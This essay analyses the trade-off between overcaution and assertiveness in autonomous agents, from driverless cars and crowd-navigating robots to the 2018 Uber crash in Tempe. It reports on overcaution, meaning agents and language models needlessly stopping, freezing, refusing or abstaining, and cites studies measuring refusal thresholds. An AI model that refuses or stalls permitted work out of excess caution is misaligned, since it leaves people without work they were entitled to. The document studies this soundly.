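# Overcaution and assertiveness in deployed autonomous agents: how the balance is set and what shifting it does

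## Two kinds of error and the setting that trades them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own next step and then takes it, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car, or a program that edits and runs code. A chatbot faces a similar choice between acting and holding back when it must answer or decline a request. An agent that works among people is overcautious when it holds back, stops, refuses or asks although acting would have been acceptable. It can also fail by acting when it should have held back. Assertiveness is the readiness to act under uncertainty. More of it reduces overcaution, but too much leads to harmful action.

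Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used the example of one of its cars coming up behind a stopped delivery truck on a two-lane street. The car can wait, or it can cross into the oncoming lane and pass. Passing is risky because the truck may hide a cyclist or an approaching van. Waiting delays the passenger and creates a queue, and some drivers in the queue will pull out around both vehicles with a worse view than the car had. A stationary car also takes up road that somebody else may need. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped to avoid a possible crash and so got in the way of emergency crews. A designer who treats stopping as the neutral default is in effect ignoring these consequences.

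### Four outcomes and a threshold

The car's sensors give ambiguous evidence about whether passing is safe. A clear road sometimes looks dangerous, and a road with a cyclist behind the truck sometimes looks clear. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later applied to human judgement, is the standard account of such decisions. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, represent the evidence as a single number. Harmless cases mostly produce low numbers and dangerous cases mostly high ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no cut-off within the overlap can sort every case correctly. The car waits when the number is above the chosen cut-off, called the threshold, and passes when it is below.

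The car is right if it waits when there is danger or passes when there is none. It raises a false alarm if it treats a harmless situation as dangerous and waits, and it makes a miss if it treats a dangerous situation as harmless and passes.

Suppose the car meets 10,000 stopped trucks, and passing would cause a collision at 200 of them. That rate is far higher than on any real street, but it keeps the numbers readable. The car estimates the probability of a collision from its evidence and waits whenever that probability exceeds the threshold.

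| Setting | Danger, car waits | Danger, car passes (miss) | No danger, car waits (false alarm) | No danger, car passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1% | 187 | 13 | 1,630 | 8,170 |
| Threshold 2.9% | 173 | 27 | 780 | 9,020 |
| Better sensors, threshold 1% | 195 | 5 | 595 | 9,205 |

With the threshold at 1%, the miss rate is 13 in 200, or 6.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 1,630 in 9,800, or 16.6%. Raising the threshold to 2.9% lowers the false-alarm rate to 8.0% but raises the miss rate to 13.5%. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, and together these pairs form the car's trade-off curve. (Textbooks usually plot the detection rate, the share of dangers that the system catches, instead of the miss rate, and call the graph an ROC curve.) The operating point is the point on the curve that somebody has chosen. It sets the balance between needless waiting and harmful passing, given how well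 the car can tell danger from safety.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that passing causes harm, C_wait the cost of a needless wait, and C_harm the cost of a harm that waiting would have avoided. Passing has an expected cost of p × C_harm. A wait turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wait. Passing is the cheaper course when

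p × C_harm < (1 − p) × C_wait

and collecting the terms in p gives

p < C_wait / (C_wait + C_harm).

If a needless wait carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 99, the threshold is 1/100, and the car passes only when it estimates the chance of harm at below 1%. Suppose passengers complain about sitting behind trucks, and the company decides it has undercounted their annoyance and triples the penalty for a wait. The threshold rises to 3/102, or about 2.9%, and the car starts to pass every truck for which p is between 1% and 2.9%. The company has not changed the sensors or the penalty for a collision. In the table, needless waits fall by about half and collisions roughly double.

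Changing the threshold is the right decision under the new weights, because it lowers the weighted total of both kinds of error from 6,177 to 5,013. Under the old weights it is a mistake, because it raises the total from 2,917 to 3,453. Which weights are correct can't be determined by calculation, and the car's passengers and passing cyclists may well disagree about them.

A company can also pick a threshold because the ride feels better, without weighing the two errors against each other. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked through the same problem for a program that offered to open a user's calendar, and observed that a threshold set directly still implies a judgment about how bad each error is. Running the formula backwards shows how much worse one error is taken to be than the other. A team that settles on 5% has, whether or not anyone said so,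 treated one collision as being as bad as nineteen needless waits.

Horvitz adds a third option, asking. Suppose the car can consult a remote human at a penalty of 0.2, and the answer is always right. With the original penalties of 1 and 99, asking beats passing once p exceeds about 0.2%, and it beats waiting until p reaches 80%. Because the penalty for asking is so small, the car should ask over most of the range. The calculation goes wrong if the hundredth question of the day carries a larger penalty than the first or gets a less careful answer.

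In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the threshold for the general case where all four outcomes carry a cost, and warns against measuring those costs from different starting points. His example is a published table of costs for bank loans that assigned a cost to refusing a good customer and none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. The same mistake is easy to make with the truck. If it waits, the passenger loses the minute whether or not there was a cyclist, so C_harm should be the cost of the collision minus the cost of the wait. This correction is trivial when the harm is much larger than the delay, but if the wait costs 1 and the collision costs 2, it raises the threshold from a third to a half.

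The formula also assumes that p is accurate. If harm follows 3% of the time in situations that the car rates at 1%, then a threshold set at 1% is actually 3%. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding the working threshold by experiment.

### Base rates

The base rate is how likely danger is before anyone looks at the evidence. In the table it is one truck in fifty. If a view of the road gives p = 1% on that street, the identical view gives p = 5.2% outside a school at the end of the day, where one truck in ten might hide a danger, because the odds of danger before looking rise from 1:49 to 1:9. This conversion, which Elkan proves, assumes that dangerous scenes look the same in both places and that harmless ones do too. A car that kept its old cut-off on the raw evidence at the school would pass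 where it should wait. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how far values should affect the amount of evidence scientists demand, conclude more generally that nobody can set such a threshold sensibly without base-rate information.

Rarer dangers also make a larger share of the waits needless, even when the detector is just as good. At the 1% threshold in the table, about one wait in ten is for a real danger. If the car moves to a street where one truck in 500 is dangerous and keeps the same cut-off on the evidence, then out of 10,000 trucks it catches about 19 of the 20 dangers and waits needlessly about 1,660 times. Only about one wait in ninety is then for a real danger.

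Swets and colleagues describe aircraft cockpits in which moderately accurate sensors and rare dangers produced so many false warnings that officials worried pilots would respond slowly or not at all. Buyers of the equipment kept specifying a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers built what they asked for. A false alarm that does little harm by itself can do much more once people have learned to ignore the alarm.

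### Moving along the curve and improving it

Better sensors make harmless and dangerous cases easier to tell apart. With the threshold still at 1%, the improved car has 5 misses and 595 false alarms (third row of the table), a combination the old car could not achieve at any threshold. The new sensors improve the curve, whereas raising the old car's threshold from 1% to 2.9% only moved it to another point on the same curve.

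Builders can use an improvement to reduce either error, as Swets and colleagues stress, and this makes announcements of progress hard to interpret. If the company fits the better sensors and raises the threshold to 2.9% at the same time, the car makes 10 misses and about 306 false alarms. Both figures are below the original 13 and 1,630, so the company can truthfully report that it reduced both errors. But it has also accepted twice as many collisions as it would have had with the new sensors at the old threshold, and only a comparison with that combination would reveal this.

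Distinguishing a trade from an improvement requires both error rates, measured on the same cases before and after the change. A fall in needless waits is not enough, because it could come from a better car or from one that is only less cautious. Overall accuracy is worse, because it can mislead. On the old sensors, raising the setting from 1% to 2.9% increases the share of correct decisions from 83.6% to 91.9% even though collisions double, because harmless trucks are much more common than dangerous ones.

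In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when testing whether language models know when to act. Two models had almost the same accuracy, although one rarely used the available tool and the other used it most of the time. Making models more willing to act raised accuracy for those that were initially reluctant and lowered it for those that were already too willing.

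Error rates have to be compared on matching cases, because a quieter street lowers both rates with no change to the car. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a test of AI agents, pairs a harmless and a risky version of each task that differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists, and replays the agent's chosen course of action in both. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the same requests with and without an added blank picture, and excludes any request where either answer lacks a verdict.

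Knowing both error rates doesn't always show whether the curve has changed. If both errors fall, the curve has improved, but if one falls and the other rises, the operating point has probably moved and the curve may have shifted as well. Swets and colleagues give two results, 80% detection with a 20% false-alarm rate and 95% detection with a 50% false-alarm rate, and point out that nobody can tell from these figures alone whether they reflect the same accuracy. To find out, one has to vary the threshold and trace the curve.

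A change in needless waits is also noticed sooner than a change in collisions. Across 500 trucks, moving to 2.9% on the old sensors cuts needless waits from about 82 to 39, which everyone will notice. Expected collisions rise from 0.6 to 1.4, an increase too small to tell from chance in a trial of that size.

In systems that learn, experiments so far suggest that the threshold can be shifted with little effect on the curve. Dong and colleagues shifted several models' readiness to act with no significant change in their ability to tell warranted actions from unwarranted ones. Training on correct answers improved that ability but also shifted readiness. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that language models' ability to discriminate stayed only approximately constant when their judgements were deliberately biased, so an adjustment meant to change only the threshold may also change the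 curve a little.

### Breaking a rule and causing harm

Every miss in the table is a collision, but an agent can also break a rule without hurting anyone. Crossing the centre line on an empty street may violate the traffic code, but waiting lawfully behind the truck may hold up an ambulance. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) discuss a very similar case in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. Where the code allows crossing only to get round an obstruction, they would let the car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. They would also let the car break a rule to avoid an imminent collision, if there is no lawful alternative and the manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care owed to someone else. That duty extends beyond the written code, so obeying every rule is not a complete defence.

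Koopman and Widen argue that violations matter in themselves, not only as a rough proxy for harm. They imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction clear. Even if a study showed that this habit reduced rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, they argue, people would still see an unreasonable risk in automating a breach of the law. I think D'Amato and colleagues give a better, practical reason, which is that if cars obey the traffic code, legislators can change what the cars do by changing the code.

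*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent breaks a constraint and, separately, how severe the consequences are when it does. Multiplying the two gives a measure of risk, but the product can hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare serious ones. An agent that commits eight violations in 100 tasks, each with a severity of 0.25, gets the same score as one that commits two violations of the maximum severity, 1.0, though few people would consider them equally bad. The paper also excludes safety from its overall reliability score, on the grounds that an average would hide rare catastrophes.

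Evaluations should also count inaction separately, because an agent that does nothing breaks very few rules. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tests AI agents on economic tasks, classifies each decision as compliant action, violation or no action. It treats a high rate of no action as a sign of abstention rather than safety.

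## Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot that stands still in a crowd breaks few rules, but it makes no progress and people have to walk around it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner, the program that chooses its path, rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or takes a long detour. People cross the same crowd without difficulty, so a safe path usually exists and the planner has wrongly rated it unsafe.

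### Why the planner stops

A typical planner records where everyone is, predicts where each person will walk over the next few seconds, and chooses the path with the best expected combination of short length and low collision risk. The robot takes one step along that path, and the planner repeats the process with new observations.

A common method of predicting where people will walk assumes that each person will keep the same velocity apart from small random changes, so the uncertainty about their position grows with time. If the estimate of someone's velocity is off by 0.3 metres per second, the predicted position is off by 0.3 metres after one second and by 1.5 metres after five. The planner therefore treats each person as a growing patch of possible positions. These patches leave space between them in a thin crowd, but in a dense one they merge and cover the floor, so any path longer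 than a few steps runs through them. Every path then exceeds the planner's risk limit, and the robot stays put. Raising the limit would get it moving but would also cause more collisions.

Better predictions look like the obvious cure. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the predicted uncertainty at a small fixed value, reasoning that the robot would replan before the errors mattered. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), argues that neither approach can work once the crowd is dense enough. He takes the extreme case in which the planner knows every person's future path exactly. The expected cost of a robot path f_R is then just its cost measured against n known paths:

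J(f_R) = c(f_R, z_1, …, z_n)

Here z_1 to z_n are the paths the people will walk, and c adds up the length of the robot's path and the penalties for hitting anyone. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor area and never removes a collision, so the best available path can only stay the same or get worse. Adding back the uncertainty about where people will walk spreads each person over more of the floor, which makes the best path worse still. If four friends walk abreast down a corridor and leave no gap, the robot can't get past them even if it knows their paths exactly.

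The predictions in this argument are "exact" only in a limited sense, because they fix everyone's path before the robot chooses its own. A truly exact prediction would include the friends stepping apart as the robot approached, and how far they step apart depends on what the robot does. The planner doesn't model that dependence, and more accurate predictions about people considered separately would not add it.

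Video filmed above a university doorway in Zurich shows people making room in this way. Walkers coming down side by side open a gap for someone going up. Trautman took ten crossings from this footage and gave two planners the same start and destination as the real pedestrian. The pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels, compared with 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation and 370 for one that expected people to make room. The noncooperative planner's paths were longer but stayed farther from people, with an average closest approach of 28 pixels against 23 for the other planner. But the people on film were making room for another person and could not react to a robot, so a live trial was needed to test whether they would do the same for a machine.

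### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

One way to include people's reactions is to assume that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks. The planner can then clear any route simply by choosing it. Trautman rejects this because the resulting robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His alternative, interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more walker and assigns a probability to every combination of robot path and human paths:

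p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z_R) × p(f_1 | z_1) × … × p(f_n | z_n)

The factor p(f_1 | z_1) is the prediction for the first person alone, given the observations z_1 of that person so far. It is a Gaussian process, which means a probability distribution over whole smooth paths instead of single positions. Every other person has a similar factor, and so does the robot, whose distribution centres on the way to its destination. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new element is the interaction term ψ, which lowers the probability of any combination in which two walkers come close together:

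ψ = product, over all pairs i, j and all future times τ, of [1 − α × exp(−d_ij(τ)² / 2h²)]

The distance between walkers i and j at time τ is d_ij(τ). (Trautman's formula omits the square, but his plot of the function includes it.) The number h sets how much room is enough, and Trautman chose it to match the closest that pedestrians came to one another. α, between 0.9 and 0.99 in his trials, sets how much closeness lowers a combination's probability. With α at 0.99, two walkers in the same spot multiply the probability by 0.01. At a distance of h the factor is 0.40, at twice that distance it is 0.87, and farther away it approaches 1, where it has no effect.

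In a simplified example, a robot and a woman approach each other head-on. Considered alone, each has an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of stepping aside. The interaction term cuts the probability that both go straight from 64% to 0.6%. It multiplies the 16% probability that only the robot steps aside by 0.87, giving about 14%, and does the same for the woman. The probability that both step aside in opposite directions stays at 4%. After these figures are rescaled to add to 100%, the probability of a collision is about 2%, the probability that only the woman steps aside is 43%, the probability that only the robot does is also 43%, and the probability that both do is 12%.

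The robot follows its part of the most probable combination, and in this case there is a tie. Suppose the designer gives the robot a 90% chance of going straight. "She steps aside" becomes more than twice as probable as "the robot steps aside", so the robot goes straight. The method treats everyone alike in form, but a designer can still make the robot more assertive by narrowing the distribution around its preferred path. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) defines a walker's flexibility, or willingness to compromise, as the width of this distribution.

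As the robot observes the woman continuing to walk straight, its planner assigns less probability to combinations in which she steps aside, and it switches to a path around her. Trautman reports that his robot did this in practice. This requires enough time and distance for the evidence to build up.

The planner cannot calculate the full distribution exactly, so it draws random sets of paths from the individual predictions and weights each set by ψ. The 2017 paper estimates that covering the possibilities takes on the order of 2 to the power 2nT samples, for n people and T time steps. With five people and ten steps that is 2 to the power 100, so a real planner examines a tiny fraction and may miss the best combination. Trautman proposes considering only whether the robot passes each person on the left or the right, which leaves 32 possibilities for five people.

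### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). A wheeled robot had to cross six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Crowd density reached one person per square metre, which is shoulder to shoulder when people are moving about. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner considered the five people the robot was most likely to collide with. The team recorded 488 runs over about three months.

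They compared five ways of steering. The noncooperative planner predicted each person's most likely path, including which food counter they were heading for, and tried to avoid those paths, assuming that people would not react to the robot. The basic cooperative planner used the formula above with one destination per person, and an extended version allowed for several possible destinations. A reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the estimated chance of collision below a limit, which the team tuned to make the planner "maximally aggressive yet always safe". In the fifth method, six people drove the robot by remote control.

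A run counted as unsafe if the test operator had to press the emergency stop, which he did when the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Trautman's thesis gives the same rule but extends it to walls. An unsafe run is therefore one in which the operator expected a collision. The operator on every run was Trautman, who had designed the cooperative planners.

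| Steering | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe rate | Rate at the noncooperative planner's mix of densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic cooperative planner | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Extended cooperative planner | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Human driver | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the extended cooperative one. That comparison overstates the difference, because the cooperative planner made more of its runs in thin crowds. The last column corrects for this by applying each cooperative planner's unsafe rate at each density to the densities the noncooperative planner faced. This raises the extended planner's rate to about 32%, roughly half the noncooperative rate instead of a third. The correction is rough, since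 some density groups contain only two or three runs, but cooperation still makes a large difference.

The noncooperative planner's unsafe runs came largely from overcaution. It planned as if nobody would make room, so it often sent the robot creeping along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to be safe. Some of the 80 emergency stops may have been to avoid hitting walls rather than diners, but the published totals don't separate the two.

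The team measured efficiency by the time taken to cross. The extended cooperative planner took about as long as the human drivers at most densities. The 2013 paper describes it as comparable to them near one person per square metre, while the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives the density as 0.8. Both comparisons cover only crossing time. Trautman had to stop 21 of the planner's runs and none of the human-driven ones. In the two densest groups, he had to stop all five of the extended planner's runs.

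When the noncooperative planner finished, it did so in reasonable time, mostly because the crowd happened to leave an opening. The reactive planner slowed sharply as the crowd grew denser. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it made no progress and waited for the crowd to thin.

Cooperation therefore reduced both kinds of error compared with the noncooperative planner. The operator stopped fewer runs, and the robot completed 81% of its crossings instead of 37%. The cooperative planner also kept moving in crowds where the reactive planner froze, but its unsafe rate was 19%, compared with zero for the reactive planner. The experiment didn't test the cooperative planner at a setting cautious enough to need no emergency stops, so it doesn't show whether that planner would still have been faster than the reactive one. The human drivers were safer and faster than the extended planner, so the robot's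 body and motors were not the limiting factor.

The setting may also have contributed to people's willingness to make room. Signs at the doors warned diners about the robot, and an operator walked within a few metres of it on every run. The first version, a camera and a laptop on a low base, was nearly invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The team also noticed that diners had trouble telling whether a motionless robot was switched off or waiting for them. When the cooperative robot could not go forward, it kept turning on the spot to look for an opening, which made its purpose clearer. One diner stepped in front of it each time it turned.

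### When people do not make room

People make room only if they notice the robot, can tell where it is going and can move out of its way. A blind person may not know it is there. A child may run towards it out of curiosity, and a wheelchair user can't step sideways and may have no space to turn. The cafeteria planner learned how people walk from recorded tracks of diners. A planner trained on people who can sidestep will assign substantial probability to a wheelchair user sidestepping, which a wheelchair can't do.

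The planner corrects itself as the person fails to move, but it may do so too late. The cafeteria robot needed about half a second to stop from full speed and would travel roughly eight centimetres in that time if it braked evenly. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a robot that braked equally hard would need two and a half seconds and nearly two metres. A mistaken assumption about who will yield is far more dangerous at that speed. Weight also matters, because a small child can do little to absorb or avoid a blow from a machine like the five-foot-tall one Farber (2016) described in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*.

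Trautman and colleagues tested reciprocal velocity obstacles, a planning method that assumes others will cooperate. It works well among robots because they all follow the same rule for sharing the work of avoidance. In the dining hall, it sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at the robot, partly because tracking was noisy and partly because people did not choose their velocities by the method's rule.

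Learning the interaction from recordings of pedestrians, instead of specifying it with a formula, doesn't remove this difficulty. The team considered one such method the most promising rival to their own, but they judged it too slow for dense crowds, and its developers had tested it with only one person and one robot. In a 2017 paper, Trautman doubted that learning from millions of examples would be enough unless the method also reduced the number of combinations to consider. A planner that learns from typical pedestrians will learn how typical pedestrians yield. It will also have to work from what the robot can see. A robot can lose track of its own position when people block its view, a problem that Fan, Cheng and colleagues set out to solve in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*. The overhead cameras in the dining hall avoided this problem.

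The interacting-Gaussian-process formula includes how likely a person is to step aside but not how much trouble it causes them. The trouble is slight for most people, but someone in a wheelchair might have to back up to the last dropped kerb. If nearly everyone yields easily, an assertive robot saves time on nearly every trip, which benefits the company and its customers. The harm falls mainly on the few people who cannot yield, so it will barely show in an average over all encounters.

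A designer could program the robot to assume that anyone in a wheelchair, with a white cane or of a child's height will never give way. The robot would be slower around those people and lose little time elsewhere. However, it would have to recognise them reliably, because whenever it failed to, it would wrongly expect them to give way. Keeping a fixed minimum distance from everybody, as safe-distance formulas for cars prescribe, would not require the robot to recognise anyone, but it would make the robot freeze again in a packed cafeteria.

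### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Ohio State University's 125 delivery robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). At a rate of one injury per 100,000 deliveries, the campus would have about two injuries a year.

In September 2023, a Starship Technologies robot knocked down a parking attendant at Arizona State University. She had made room for it and waited for it to pass, but when she walked behind it, it reversed into her. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee* (2024), the robot drove a short way off, then reversed and hit her again while she was on the ground. Police said that video footage confirmed her account. She reported back pain and a four-inch cut on her arm. According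 to the police file revealed in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, a Starship employee wanted her details so that he could offer insurance information and promotional codes.

The attendant, Trudy Perez, who was 73 at the time, has since sued. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), her complaint alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, so it is unclear whether the software was at fault. In either case, a planner that correctly predicted that she would yield would not have protected her, because she also needed to be able to predict the robot.

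The suit also accuses Starship of breaching a duty to yield to pedestrians. The cafeteria method includes no such duty, because it treats the robot and the people around it as equals who share the work of avoiding each other. Where pedestrians have the right of way, a robot could break the law by following the most probable combination of paths, if that combination depends on a pedestrian stepping aside. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains more broadly that delivery robots too often fail to grasp the rules of the road or the sidewalk.

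A robot can also get in someone's way while trying to yield. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he encountered a Serve Robotics delivery robot. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that the robot repeatedly swerved into his path and then braked suddenly, causing a collision. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025) quotes Chaney telling a media company that the robot then backed into him. Serve said the robot had tried to let him go first and then stopped completely, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). Soap Central reports that the company denied the robot had reversed.

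If Serve is right about what the robot was doing, the encounter resembles the tie in the head-on example, where either party could give way and each has to guess what the other will do. A robot that keeps changing course is hard to pass, and stopping suddenly in front of a moving scooter doesn't help. Committing early to one side would be more assertive and might well be safer, because the other person would know where to go. Assertiveness can therefore reduce collisions when it means being decisive, though it can also cause them when it means expecting others to move.

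Other recent injuries involved robots in traffic. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reports that a robot drove into a cyclist in Jersey City, breaking the cyclist's shoulder and causing a head injury. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that a robot in Estonia entered the road and caused a collision with a bus, injuring nine people. These cases show that serious harm occurs, but they don't give an injury rate without the number of trips and near misses. They also don't show whether robots have become more assertive, because nobody published a count of needless stops alongside them.

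At the end of August 2026, several delivery robots from the company Coco bunched together and clogged a Chicago sidewalk. Coco told ABC7 Los Angeles that an error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Driverless taxis caused similar trouble on a larger scale when they stalled in San Francisco during a blackout. A cluster of robots is a nuisance for a runner, but it may force someone in a wheelchair to turn back or go into the road.

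GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that after some of Serve's robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, the company changed the software so that they slow down near shelters. This delays the robots a little where a crash is most likely and doesn't change their speed elsewhere. The article also explains that sound does not pass through glass, so a sensor that uses sound can detect a pane that other sensors detect poorly. Unlike slowing down alone, such a sensor makes the robot better at telling a clear path from a blocked one.

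Some people deliberately refuse to make room for robots. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, reports that in October 2026 police handcuffed and led away a 78-year-old retired professor who had blocked a delivery robot to protest the fleet in her neighbourhood. A planner can respond to such a person by going around her or waiting, which adds to the delivery time. Once the police remove her, the burden falls on her instead, and adjusting the planner can't settle whether it should.

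## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: braking held back to avoid false alarms

A car that brakes hard for no reason at 45 mph can injure the people inside and may be hit from behind. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had this problem with its test cars, so its engineers made the software wait before any emergency braking. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

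### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. At 9:58 p.m., Herzberg was crossing the lamp-lit road from the car's left to its right, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's own data to reconstruct the timeline below, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

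| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
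| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
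| 0.02 | 39 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the software off |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based each prediction on an object's past positions and on what objects with that label usually do. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the past positions. It assumed that unknown objects would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane once its label had lasted long enough for some history to build up. For more than four seconds, it therefore predicted that Herzberg would stay still or move parallel to the car, while she was walking into its path.

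The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously tracked someone as a pedestrian. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

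### The one-second hold

In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 g, or a change in braking force faster than 5 m/s² per second. If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software calculated whether braking within those two limits would still prevent the collision, and if so, it braked up to the limits. If that would not be enough, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

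Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause what the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". False alarms were a real problem. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* (2018), a former operator, Ryan Kelley, describes a day in December 2017 when a new software release made his car brake hard for anyone walking on a sidewalk. After three hours he had a pounding headache and tunnel vision. A manager tried the car himself and suspended the route. Uber's cars were also often hit from behind. They had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those collisions followed a needless stop.

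Waiting for more evidence can be sensible, because many false alarms disappear by the next sensor reading. But at 43 mph, the car covers about 19 metres during a one-second hold, nearly the whole distance it needs to stop. The hold also worked badly with the rule that followed it. An emergency by definition already required braking beyond Uber's limits, and after another second of driving towards the same obstacle, the car would need to brake even harder. Unless the obstacle moved or the car found a way round it, the software would calculate that it couldn't prevent the collision and would not brake hard.

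### The operator as backup

Uber relied on the operator to cover this gap. Its procedures told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to step in if a collision was imminent. But the software gave no signal when a hold began, so the operator couldn't tell whether the car was holding back its brakes or about to use them. The only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act.

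The NTSB doesn't explain why Uber left out an earlier alert. An alert at the start of every hold would have sounded for every false alarm, and operators might have learned to ignore it. But a needless chime does far less harm than a needless hard stop, so it makes sense to set a lower threshold for the chime. The Volvo's factory system, which Uber had switched off, worked this way. In Volvo's later simulation of the crash, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

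Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. In a night-time test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away.

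The operator's inattention broke Uber's rules, but it was foreseeable, much like people approving a coding agent's prompts without reading them. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly, and worse when it seldom fails. This suggests that holding back braking to avoid needless stops also gives the operator fewer reminders to pay attention, even though the operator's attention is then the main protection in an emergency.

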